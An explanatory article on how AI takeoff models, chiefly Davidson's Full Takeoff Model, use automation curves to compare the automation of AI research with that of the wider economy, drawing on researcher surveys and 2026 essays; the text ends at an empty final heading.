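# Automation of AI research and of the wider economy in models of AI takeoff

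## What is an automation curve, and what do takeoff models use it for?

Models of AI takeoff are economic simulations of how quickly AI could go from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing nearly all of it. Estimates of the length of this period, called the takeoff, run from months to decades. Many of the models contain an automation curve, a function that gives the share of a set of tasks that AI can perform at each level of the computing power behind it. Some models use one curve for the whole economy, while others add a separate curve for AI research because that research improves AI.

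*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) illustrates a world in which research is somewhat easier to automate than other work, with AI able to do 40% of AI researchers' work but only 20% of the work in the whole economy. By a rule from the report, explained below, the economy would then produce between 1.25 and about 2 times as much, while AI research would go between 1.7 and 4.6 times as fast. Faster research would produce better AI, which could take over more tasks everywhere, so the economy's share would soon rise above 20%. If the figures were reversed, the larger boost would go to the economy, and much of it would reach AI only after the extra income had paid for more chips.

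### Counting tasks

Davidson wrote the report at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He measures takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. With a 5% threshold, a few isolated successes such as automated driving could mark the start of takeoff, and with a 50% threshold, AI might already be transforming the world before takeoff started.

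Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with the brain. A plumber's cognitive tasks include inspecting the leak and deciding how to fix it, but not the purely physical part of the repair. Each task is weighted by its economic value in 2020, which for human work is roughly the wages employers pay for it, so "20% of tasks" means 20% of the wage bill. Davidson puts world output at about $100 trillion a year, about half of which goes to labour, so AI that took over 20% of that work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

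He lists several weaknesses of the measure. Nobody has a good way to observe what percentage of cognitive tasks AI can perform, and new tasks keep appearing in the economy while the weights stay fixed at their 2020 values. Research tasks, meaning the work people do to improve AI software and, in some models, AI chips, can be weighted by hours instead. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts a research task that takes a person T hours as T units of research input.

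### Effective compute and the curve

The horizontal axis of an automation curve is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Engineers count physical computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the FLOP, the same amount of physical computation provides twice the effective compute. In Davidson's example, one FLOP used with 2025 software might accomplish as much as ten used with 2020 software. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth from the research institute Epoch AI, cites studies in which the computation needed to reach a fixed benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months.

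This is a strong simplification. It treats every advance in ideas as equivalent to owning more chips, and it leaves out training data, an omission that Davidson and Epoch AI both list as a limitation.

*GATE* gives the curve about the simplest shape it could have, a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Between a starting level of effective compute C₀ and the level at which AI can do everything, the share of tasks is

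f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log₁₀(C / C₀) / G

where f₀ is the share that AI can already do at C₀ and G is the distance from C₀ to full automation in orders of magnitude, that is, in factors of ten. If f₀ is 20% and G is 4, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points.

G is then the effective compute gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson, who calls it the effective FLOP gap, puts it at about four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, and finds anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence is thin and conflicting. Comparing brain size with IQ in humans suggests a gap of about two orders of magnitude. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap would take two more improvements of that size, which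 gives about five. The gap is more than five if the hardest tasks require AI to learn from month-long stretches of work instead of ten-second ones.

If the research curve lies one order of magnitude to the left of the economy's curve, AI can do 40% of research tasks when it can do 20% of economy-wide tasks, which is the case described at the start. Ten times more effective compute raises those shares to 60% of research tasks and 40% of economy-wide tasks. The modeller has to assume or estimate how far apart the curves lie and which one is further left.

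A takeoff can be fast even if the automation curve is smooth. In a review of Davidson's report, the blog Astral Codex Ten compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

### The gain from partial automation

The models use a task-based account of production from growth economics to convert the share of tasks automated into a gain in output. The output of an economy or a research laboratory combines many different tasks, and AI takes them over one by one, starting with those that need the least effective compute. The tasks are complements, so more of one makes up only partly for a shortage of another. A laboratory that can write ten times as much code will produce much less than ten times as much research if it still has to wait for people to decide which experiments are worth running. Those decisions are then a bottleneck,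 a task or input that AI cannot replace and that limits total output however much AI does elsewhere.

If AI takes over a share f of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 1 − f, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human effort as before. If AI raises output on its own tasks by the same factor, total output also rises by that factor, which is Davidson's minimum gain. But AI labour is cheap to copy, so AI will probably do more than this, and total output will rise further until the human tasks limit it.

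The maximum follows from the formula that these models use to combine tasks,

Y = (∫ yᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

in which yᵢ is the amount done of task i and ρ sets how badly a shortage in one task hurts the whole. When ρ is negative, a task that AI performs in unlimited quantity drops out of the sum. Only the human tasks remain, a share 1 − f of the total, each done 1/(1 − f) times as much as before. Output therefore cannot rise by more than

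[1/(1 − f)]^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5, which makes the exponent 3, so the maximum gain is the minimum gain cubed.

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum gain | Maximum gain, Davidson's assumption (exponent 3) | Maximum gain with stronger bottlenecks (exponent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 1.95× | 1.6× |
| 40% | 1.7× | 4.6× | 2.8× |
| 50% | 2× | 8× | 4× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× | 16× |

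Automation raises output more at later points on the curve. Going from nothing to 20% automation raises output by at least 25%, while going from 50% to 75% at least doubles it. Once research and the wider economy are both more than half automated, a modest lead in research automation can therefore produce a large difference in speed.

The exponent deserves the most suspicion. Tadepalli derives the same ceiling for AI research using the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another, and the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ). Tadepalli reports that calibrated models of AI-driven growth set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, which gives exponents from 2 to 3, so Davidson's figure is at the high end. These values draw on estimates of how capital replaces labour across whole economies, which may be a poor guide to substitution within an AI company. Tadepalli's own range for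 σ runs from 0 to 0.83. At 0 the maximum gain equals the minimum, and at 0.83 automating half of the tasks could raise output almost 60-fold.

To reach the minimum gain, AI must supply as much labour on each automated task as people now supply on each remaining one. By Tadepalli's equations, that takes as much labour as the entire human workforce supplies when f is 50%, and three times as much when f is 75%. People must also move to the remaining tasks. Davidson assumes that they do so without delay, and regards this as a limitation mainly for jobs that AI takes over completely, since a worker who loses only part of a job can do more of the rest. If displaced workers stayed idle, his maximum would lose one of its three factors of 1/(1 − f), and the minimum would be no gain at all.

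For research, the rule gives only the immediate jump in the rate of progress. Davidson notes that faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the jump overstates the longer-run rate, perhaps by a lot if the effective compute gap is wide. Software research also needs experiment compute, the chips on which researchers test ideas, so unlimited AI researchers who share a limited stock of chips may spend much of their time waiting.

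### Three loops

The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar, and dollars spent. AI can raise each of them, which gives takeoff models three feedback loops.

In the software loop, AI does research on algorithms, better algorithms raise effective compute, and the resulting AI is a better researcher. A software advance improves every chip already in use. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that developers can put an improved system back to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction. In the chip loop, AI helps to design chips and the equipment that makes them, but in *GATE* a better design benefits only the chips that companies buy afterwards. In the money loop, AI does tasks across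 the economy, output grows, and part of the larger output pays for bigger training runs.

A modeller might want separate automation curves for research tasks, which drive the software and chip loops, and economy-wide tasks, which drive the money loop. The Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind Davidson's report, has three production functions, which the online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists as goods and services, hardware research and software research. If AI automates research tasks first, its early gains go into the software loop, which has the shortest delay. The result may be a software-driven takeoff, provided that better software keeps speeding up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of further improvements. If AI automates economy-wide tasks first, the early gains have to pass through investment and chip factories, leading to an economy-driven takeoff.

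Takeoff time is roughly the effective compute gap divided by the speed of crossing it. Davidson first estimates this speed without feedback loops, as if people built ever better AI but used it only for demonstrations. In that case, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years.

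To show how much the loops speed up automation, he uses a toy calculation in which progress runs at 1/x times its original speed, where x is the share of tasks that AI has not yet automated. This is the minimum gain from the rule above, with a single curve for all work. Without feedback, going from x = 0.8 to x = 0 takes 0.8 units of time. With feedback, each small step takes only x times as long, so the total is 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times faster. His full simulation gives about the same ratio. Most of the acceleration comes late, and automating the last quarter of all tasks takes one-eighth as long as it would without AI's help.

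### What AI could do and what people use it for

Automation curves describe what AI could do, and actual use may lag well behind. In Davidson's definition, AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange the work, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who now does it. Both conditions can be met before anyone has made the change.

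Davidson therefore separates the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of impact, and generally expects impact to come more slowly because of human caution and other delays in putting AI to use. He expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production, where no customer sees the AI at work and fewer regulations apply. So even if the two curves coincided, AI could transform research before it transformed most other work. He also allows that, in the end, AI far above human ability could remove the remaining obstacles itself, so that most of the impact arrives at once.

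This distinction makes the curves hard to estimate from economic data. In 2023, Davidson inferred from estimates of the AI market, which ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. But market size reflects what customers have bought, so if firms were slow to adopt tools that would already have paid for themselves, AI could readily automate more tasks than the revenue suggested.

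## Why was AI research once expected to be automated last, and why do many now expect it first?

Modellers who treat the automation of AI research separately have to decide whether it runs ahead of automation in the wider economy or behind it. In 2016, most AI researchers would probably have put it far behind. In a survey that year, they expected AI to drive trucks, sell goods in shops and perform surgery decades before it could do their own job. By 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his essay *Automating AI Research* that he saw a 60% or greater chance that AI would be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

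### What AI researchers forecast

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the 2016 survey, which went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Of these, 352 (21%) responded, and some of them estimated when AI would fully automate four jobs: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. In the questionnaire, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a job counts as fully automatable once machines without human help could do it better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

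Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each milestone. The other half estimated the chance that AI would reach it within 10, 20 and 50 years. The table shows median answers from *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the fuller account of the results by AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
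|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% | 10% |
| All occupations | 90 | 0.01% | 3% |

The typical respondent who named dates therefore expected AI to match surgeons in about 2046 and AI researchers in about 2066. The pooled dates in the published paper are 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail and 2053 for surgeons. For AI researchers, they are 2096 among respondents who had been undergraduates in Europe, 2125 among those in Asia and 2140 among those in North America.

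The gap between 50 years and 80 or more comes largely from the method. For the paper, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and combined the two forms of the question. People who gave probabilities consistently expected automation later than people who gave dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. Either method puts AI researcher last of the four jobs, but its date could easily move by decades.

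Some of the answers are inconsistent. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected AI researchers to be automated in 109 years, but all occupations, which include AI researchers, in 104. A separate group gave a median of 40 years until machines would outperform people at every task, ten years earlier than the median for AI researchers alone. Asking people to think through particular jobs made their forecasts much later.

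The 2016 forecasts for single tasks show a similar ranking. Respondents expected AI to fold laundry in about 6 years and assemble any LEGO set in about 8, but to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition only after 34 years and to prove publishable theorems routinely after 43. They seem to have considered abstract thought harder to automate than manual work.

AI Impacts (2022) asked about the same four jobs, again telling respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a third round from late 2023, which kept the four jobs but surveyed researchers from six publication venues instead of two and collected 2,778 responses. The wider sample does not appear to explain the changes in the forecasts, since researchers from the original two venues answered much like the rest.

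Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the two dates remain about 70 years apart. They suggest that some respondents may have counted physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may have forecast adoption despite instructions not to.

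In the 2023 round, respondents also named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical occupations, which includes computer science researchers, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. So even after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, many AI researchers expected work like theirs to be among the last automated. They may have been biased, since people know the difficult parts of their own job better than those of a surgeon's or a shop assistant's.

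Respondents to the same survey expected AI to do some parts of AI research much sooner. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able to fine-tune a language model by itself, which means training an existing model further to improve it, by 2028. They expected AI to be able to replicate a good machine-learning paper in 12 years and to carry out a study and write such a paper in 19, two years after it could install the wiring in a new house.

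The forecast date for fine-tuning looks too late. Clark reports that by spring 2026 AI agents could fine-tune small language models and get about half the improvement that human researchers had achieved.

### From last to first

In these surveys, Grace and colleagues also asked about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research, including AI research. But they asked how fast progress would become after machines could do every task. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of that point.

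In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, suggested that the loop could start earlier, with AI that could do everything people do to advance science and technology. He called this a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, and argued that it would be enough to transform the century even if it could not do every job. In 2023, Davidson's takeoff model allowed AI to take over research faster than other work.

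By early 2025, the standard story in San Francisco had become that AI research would be automated first, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. In this story, a company builds AI that matches its best researchers and runs millions of copies of it. These copies develop better AI until it greatly surpasses people, and that AI then automates the rest of the economy.

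Two essays in 2026 treated the automation of AI research as having already begun. Dean Ball claimed in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in his AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the leading American AI companies had begun to automate large fractions of their research and engineering. He expected each company's effective workforce to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AI making up nearly all of it. Clark bases his later forecast mainly on public benchmarks and papers, although he works for a company that is trying to bring about what he predicts.

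Neither essay compares AI research with the rest of the economy in any detail. Clark even thinks the evidence on AI research points to AI that can run businesses, though he does expect slow physical processes such as drug trials to hold back a few industries. Showing that AI research will be automated first, and not merely soon, requires reasons why it is easier to automate than other cognitive work.

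### Why research might come first

One reason many now expect AI research to be automated first is that so much of the work is writing code. Ball describes AI research as finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing experiments on how to train models, and building the software through which people use them. He thinks a great deal of this amounts to software engineering. In his hypothetical laboratory of 1,000 technical staff, 800 look for gains within current methods and 200 explore new ones, and both groups do a huge amount of their work by writing code.

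Clark gives a similar description. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. But mostly, he says, developers scale up a system that works, fix what breaks and scale it again. AI could do this without being very original. If he and Ball are right, an AI that writes good code would take over a large share of research tasks at once. It would do the same to other programmers' tasks, so this is a reason to expect AI research to be automated before the average job, but not before software work in general.

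Researchers can also check much of the work by running it. Clark gives the example of kernels, low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. Developers can time a new kernel to see whether it is faster, so they can automatically reward an AI for each improvement.

AI has also improved quickly at other tasks whose results can be checked. Anthropic tests its models by having them speed up a small training program. A person is expected to need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. The models' average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. On CORE-Bench, where an AI must reproduce a paper's results from the paper's code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

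These numbers come from tasks that can be scored. Choosing a good research question is much harder to benchmark, so rapid progress on benchmarks may overstate progress on research as a whole.

AI research also involves almost no physical work. An AI would need a robot to replace a surgeon, but an AI researcher works almost entirely at a computer. This difference probably explains much of why the 2016 ranking now looks wrong. It matters less in the takeoff models, because Davidson's model counts only cognitive tasks in the wider economy. It also cannot by itself explain why AI researchers would be automated before accountants and lawyers, who do most of their work at a desk too.

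AI developers have an advantage in automating AI research because it is their own work. Their staff can write practice tasks, recognise a good answer and notice where the AI fails, which would be harder with, say, insurance claims. They are also deliberately trying to automate it. Clark notes that OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, that Anthropic publishes work on automated alignment researchers, and that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised $500 million to automate AI research.

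In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI companies to earn more from AI that can browse the internet, use commercial software and do ordinary office work than from AI that does research and development. Their reason is that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research and development. Companies may pursue both goals, and a company that expects better AI to increase all of its future revenue has a reason to automate its own research that does not appear in those wage figures.

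The last reason is that the delays Davidson describes in putting AI to use are likely to be shorter inside an AI company's own laboratory, where few customers or regulators can slow adoption.

### Why it might not

Researchers have to exercise judgement over long projects. Early in 2026, Ball found AI models unreliable on experiments lasting several days, and thought they often failed altogether to come up with interesting hypotheses and research agendas. A brilliant researcher may spend months refining an idea, recruiting colleagues and persuading managers to allocate computing power to test it. Ball expects the internal politics of dividing up computing power to be much harder to automate than coding.

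The length of tasks that AI can handle has grown quickly, though. Inference Magazine reports that on a test called RE-Bench, the AI models of late 2024 beat human experts when both had two hours, but with more time the experts kept improving while the models levelled off. Clark cites the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. This "time horizon" rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. He adds that many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take only a few hours.

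This trend weakens the objection but does not remove it. A 12-hour test task comes with a set goal, while a senior researcher has to decide which goals to pursue over the next six months.

Feedback on big ideas is also slow and expensive. Developers can time a kernel immediately, but a new training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Clark describes a team of Anthropic's AI agents that beat a human-designed baseline on a safety research problem at small scale, but the result did not yet carry over to a production model. Developers can afford few full-scale training runs, so AI has far fewer chances to learn which big ideas work than to learn how to write fast kernels.

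Inference Magazine claims that AI companies have enough researchers but too little computing power for experiments, and quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the Gemini programme might go five times faster with ten times the computing power. Copies of an AI researcher would compete with experiments for the same chips. The magazine concludes that a company should run copies only if their ideas are better than those of its best people. That seems too strong, because AI that only writes code and analyses results could still free people to design better experiments. But the shortage makes an AI's judgement about which experiments to run more valuable than its speed.

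Erdil and Barnett reject the view that research will be automated first. They argue that most research jobs require much more than forming hypotheses, doing mathematics and writing code, the work that reasoning models seem well suited to. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O\*NET, an American survey of what workers in each occupation do, and judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for only six, including just one of the five most important.

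They then had the language model GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, and much of the work needed physical presence or complicated use of computers. To replace researchers completely, they say, AI would have to operate software, coordinate with teams, complete long, complex projects and handle physical equipment. An AI that could do all this could already do most other jobs, so they expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary work before it fully takes over research.

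Medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research because its most important task on the O\*NET list is following safety procedures when handling toxic materials, and AI researchers have no equivalent. Without the physical tasks, the argument rests on the ability to act independently, keep track of a lot of context and work well with other people. It still has force, since those abilities would be as useful to an IT specialist or an estate agent as to an AI researcher. It is weaker if AI can become very good at the work its developers train it for without becoming equally good at everything else. Clark allows for something like this when he suggests that mathematics and computer science may be unusually suited to AI-driven invention.

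### Single tasks and whole jobs

The arguments about code and quick checking concern single tasks. Those about long-term judgement and Erdil and Barnett's list of abilities concern the whole job, as did the survey question about AI researchers. Slow feedback makes some research tasks hard for AI to learn, and that alone may keep it from taking over the whole job.

Both sides could therefore be right. Suppose that AI could do 80% of research tasks when it could do 40% of tasks across the economy, but that the last tenth of research, choosing what to work on, had to wait until AI could do nearly everything else. Erdil and Barnett would be right that AI could not replace a researcher before it could replace most other workers. But for most of the transition, research would have been more automated than the wider economy. With 80% of its tasks automated, research would go at least five times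 as fast by Davidson's minimum rule, provided there was enough AI labour and people moved to the remaining tasks.

Erdil and Barnett doubt that partial automation would do so much. They point out that researchers have long handed over parts of their programming, first to specialised software libraries and more recently to language models, without dramatically accelerating science. They infer that research tasks are fairly strong complements. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because when they wrote in 2025, the tools did much less of the job than Clark and Ball describe a year later.

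Ball is unsure how large the gain would be. If researchers were missing many easy improvements for lack of time, he says, ten times as many researchers might make ten times as much progress in algorithmic efficiency each year, though he thinks this unlikely. If they were already finding most of the useful improvements, AI might only double the rate of progress or raise it by 20%.

Clark's forecast for 2028 is about the whole job, but his evidence better supports his claims about tasks. He concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that it is not clear how much of AI research it can automate. Writing in 2026, he did not think AI could yet invent radically new ideas. His forecast that AI will build its own successor therefore relies on one of two possibilities. Scaling may make models creative enough to propose new directions, or steady engineering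 may be enough without such ideas, though progress would be slower.

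## How does the Full Takeoff Model separate AI research from the rest of the economy?

The Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind Davidson's 2023 report, tracks the automation of tasks rather than whole jobs, so automation of AI research can be ahead of other work long before AI completely replaces any researcher. The model gives research its own automation curve. Davidson also assumes that research needs less equipment than ordinary production and that people will set aside a large share of the world's AI chips for it. Under these assumptions, AI would speed up research before it added much to the money that pays for chips, even if research and the rest of the economy had identical automation curves.

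### How the simulation runs

At each step, the model calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, and the automation curves convert it into the shares of tasks that AI can do. Three production functions, which are formulas for how much output a mix of inputs yields, then combine equipment, human labour and AI labour into goods and services, chip research and software research. These outputs drive the money, chip and software loops, so the next step starts with more effective compute.

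The flow chart in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has one level of automation for goods and services and another for research on both chips and software. The number of workers and the general level of technology follow paths the modeller chooses in advance.

The *Takeoff speeds report*, the much longer document that Davidson's 2023 paper summarises, explains the curves with a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Human abilities form a landscape, and AI is a rising tide that has already covered the lowest ground, such as arithmetic and chess. On the map for the economy-wide curve, each task's area is proportional to the wages people earn for it. On the map for the research curve, it is proportional to the task's share of research. The same tide can therefore cover 40% of the research map and 20% of the economy's map. In Davidson's best guess, it covers 20% of the economy's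 map when someone trains a model with the equivalent of 10³² FLOP using 2020 algorithms, and all of it at 10³⁶.

Automating a task also requires enough chips to run AI in place of the people who do it. A chip shortage would seldom delay the automation of research, though, because so few people work in it. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a figure of 1.6 million people working in AI software research in 2022, but Davidson admits that the true number is 10 to 100 times smaller. He also guesses that AI as capable as a human researcher would produce about 60 times as much, since it could think faster, never sleep and consist entirely of copies of the best researcher.

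### Why AI overtakes human investment sooner in research

Davidson first works with a simplified version of the production functions, in which the inputs multiply together. For software research, this is

I = L^(1 − f) × C^f

where I is the amount of research done in a year, L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute used to run AI researchers and f is the share of tasks that AI has automated. If f is 0, only people count, and if f is 1, only AI does. In between, the exponents move gradually from people to AI.

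Chip research needs machines for testing materials and new designs, and neither people nor AI can stand in for them. Davidson gives this equipment, K, a fixed share of 30%:

I = K^0.3 × L^(0.7 × (1 − f)) × C^(0.7 × f)

For goods and services, the share of equipment rises to 50%:

Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5 × (1 − f)) × C^(0.5 × f)

Here f is the share of economy-wide tasks, which can differ from the share of research tasks.

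The data behind these shares are rough. The 30% comes from general research and development figures, where labour accounts for 65% of costs, or perhaps as much as 90%. The 50% comes from labour's share of world income, which includes payment for physical work that software cannot do. Davidson acknowledges that 50% is too high for cognitive labour worldwide, but says he cares more about its share in the chip industry, since that affects how many chips people can buy.

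When inputs multiply like this, the growth rate of output is the sum of the growth rates of the inputs, each multiplied by its exponent. Suppose effective compute grows by 100% a year, which is about 2.7-fold because Davidson uses continuously compounded rates. AI then adds f × 100% to the yearly growth of software research, f × 70% to that of chip research and f × 50% to that of goods and services.

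He compares these numbers with how fast people would increase their own investment once they "wake up" to the economic potential of AI. He assumes this will happen when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks across the economy. He guesses that investment would then grow by 25% a year for software research, slightly above the recent rate of 20%. For chip research he guesses 17%, partly because the research budgets of the chip companies ASML and Nvidia grew by 17% and 19% a year between 2016 and 2021. For spending on chips he guesses 22%, based on the growth of the chip industry, the time it takes to build a factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime.

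| | Software research | Chip research | Spending on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done by equipment | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Yearly growth from human investment | 25% | 17% | 22% |
| Yearly growth from AI | f × 100% | f × 70% | f × 50% |
| Share of tasks at which AI adds more than people | 25% | 24% | 44% |

AI becomes the main source of growth in research at about 25% automation, but in chip spending only at about 44%. Equipment accounts for most of the difference. If goods and services needed only as much equipment as chip research does, the threshold for spending would fall to 31%. The rest comes from Davidson's guess that human investment is higher in chip spending than in chip research.

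The exact thresholds depend on simplifications. As AI takes over tasks, people do a smaller share of the work, so growth in their numbers contributes less. Allowing for this lowers the software threshold to 20%. Tasks that AI cannot yet do would limit the gains from those it can, which raises all three thresholds. In a footnote, Davidson guesses that the realistic figure for software is about 35%. The threshold for chip spending would also be higher if cognitive labour's share of production were less than half. At a share of 40%, AI would need to automate 55% of economy-wide tasks before it added more than people did.

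These percentages refer to different sets of tasks, so moving the research curve to the left would lengthen the interval between the thresholds. Suppose that both curves are straight lines like the one in *GATE*, with a gap of four orders of magnitude. If they coincided, going from the research threshold to the spending threshold would take about one order of magnitude, or two years at the pace Davidson estimates without AI's help. If research were one order of magnitude easier to automate, the interval would be about two orders of magnitude, or four years. AI's help would shorten the time in both cases.

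Davidson also makes the research loop look stronger relative to the money loop by treating the two differently. After people wake up to AI, the share of the world's effective compute that runs AI software researchers rises quickly to about 10% in the *Takeoff speeds report* and to about 20% in the summary. He makes no such allowance for AI that builds chip factories or increases their output. Spending on chips speeds up only as much as the whole economy does, so if AI raises world growth from 3% to 5%, chip spending grows by 24% a year instead of 22%. He calls this conservative, since demand for chips would probably draw a disproportionate share of AI labour into making them.

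### Bottlenecks and returns

The full model replaces the simple multiplication with a formula in which a shortage of one task limits the rest, and equipment remains a separate bottleneck. Davidson sets the strength of the equipment bottleneck with what he calls a wild guess. If unlimited AI did all the cognitive work but nobody built more equipment, he thinks the economy would produce about 6 times as much, while chip research would go about 100 times as fast. For software research, the chips used for experiments take the place of equipment. These settings are another reason AI matters more for research than for goods and services in the model.

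The same amount of extra research also yields different amounts of progress. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that each doubling of cumulative chip research leads to 5.2 doublings of computation per dollar. The estimate is based on the prices of graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, from 2006 to 2022, when computation per dollar grew by 28% a year and cumulative research by 5.4%.

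For software, the corresponding figure is the returns to software research, r. Davidson estimates it from image recognition, where the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months while research on computer vision grew by an estimated 20% a year. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research gives about 2.5. He halves this to 1.25 because researchers can quickly tell whether an image classifier has improved but would find it harder to make progress on training an AI that nobody has built before. In his random runs of the model, r ranges from 0.8 to 5.

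Chip research has much higher returns, but they take longer to arrive. If spending on it jumped to 17% annual growth, cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach even 10% annual growth, not counting any delay in making the new chips.

### Lower training requirements for research tasks

The curves also differ, because Davidson assumes that AI can learn research tasks with somewhat less effective compute than tasks in the wider economy.

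Davidson presents this as a judgement, not a measurement. The reasons for expecting AI to automate research first make it plausible but don't establish the distance between the curves. To account for this uncertainty, he varies the distance from run to run, and in some runs research is significantly easier to automate than other work.

For each of his 10,000 runs, he draws every parameter at random from a range between a conservative value, which makes takeoff slower, and an aggressive value, which makes it faster. Half of the draws fall on each side of his best guess. He rejects any combination that implies AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This check therefore allows research to be five times as automated as other work today.

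### How much faster takeoff becomes

In the model, takeoff lasts about 5 years with all parameters at their best guesses, and would last about 12 without any help from AI. The median takeoff in the random runs is shorter than 5 years for two reasons. Rejecting parameter combinations that conflict with the present reduces the median effective compute gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, which shortens takeoff to about 4 years. The possibility that research is easier to automate shortens it further, to about 3 years.

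Davidson also repeated the exercise with a much lower requirement for full automation, a median of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶. His own forecast allows for factors the model leaves out. The table gives the median number of years from 20% to 100% automation, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

| | Economy-wide tasks | Research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 2.9 (0.8 to 12.5) | 4.3 (1.6 to 14.6) |
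| Runs with lower training requirement | 1.7 (0.5 to 6.1) | 3.7 (1.7 to 9.1) |
| Davidson's own forecast | 3 (0.3 to 20) | 5 (1 to 25) |

The research figure is longer because AI reaches 20% of research tasks earlier, when progress is still slow. It does not mean that research is harder to automate.

The year saved by easier research is small compared with the uncertainty. In the main runs, the 90th percentile is more than 15 times the 10th. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for economy-wide tasks, while another published version of the same result gives 2.9. That difference is almost as large as the effect of easier research.

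To find out which inputs matter most, Davidson moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He ranks the seven most important for takeoff speed as follows:

1. the training compute needed for full automation
2. the effective compute gap
3. how much progress is lost when more researchers work in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier research is to automate than the wider economy
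6. how tightly the tasks AI cannot yet do limit research
7. how far AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer

The distance between the curves ranks fifth among the inputs, but this probably understates the importance of automating research. The third, fourth and sixth inputs also determine how much AI progress a given amount of automated research produces. Changing the inputs one at a time doesn't show how they interact, and an early lead in research automation matters much more if the returns to research are high. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduces the model's public website, calls the exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

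Davidson attributes the runs in which takeoff lasts less than a year mostly to two causes. In some, the effective compute gap is small, so companies can cross it quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run. In others, AI has already automated much of AI research by the time it can do 20% of the tasks in the economy.

### What the model leaves out

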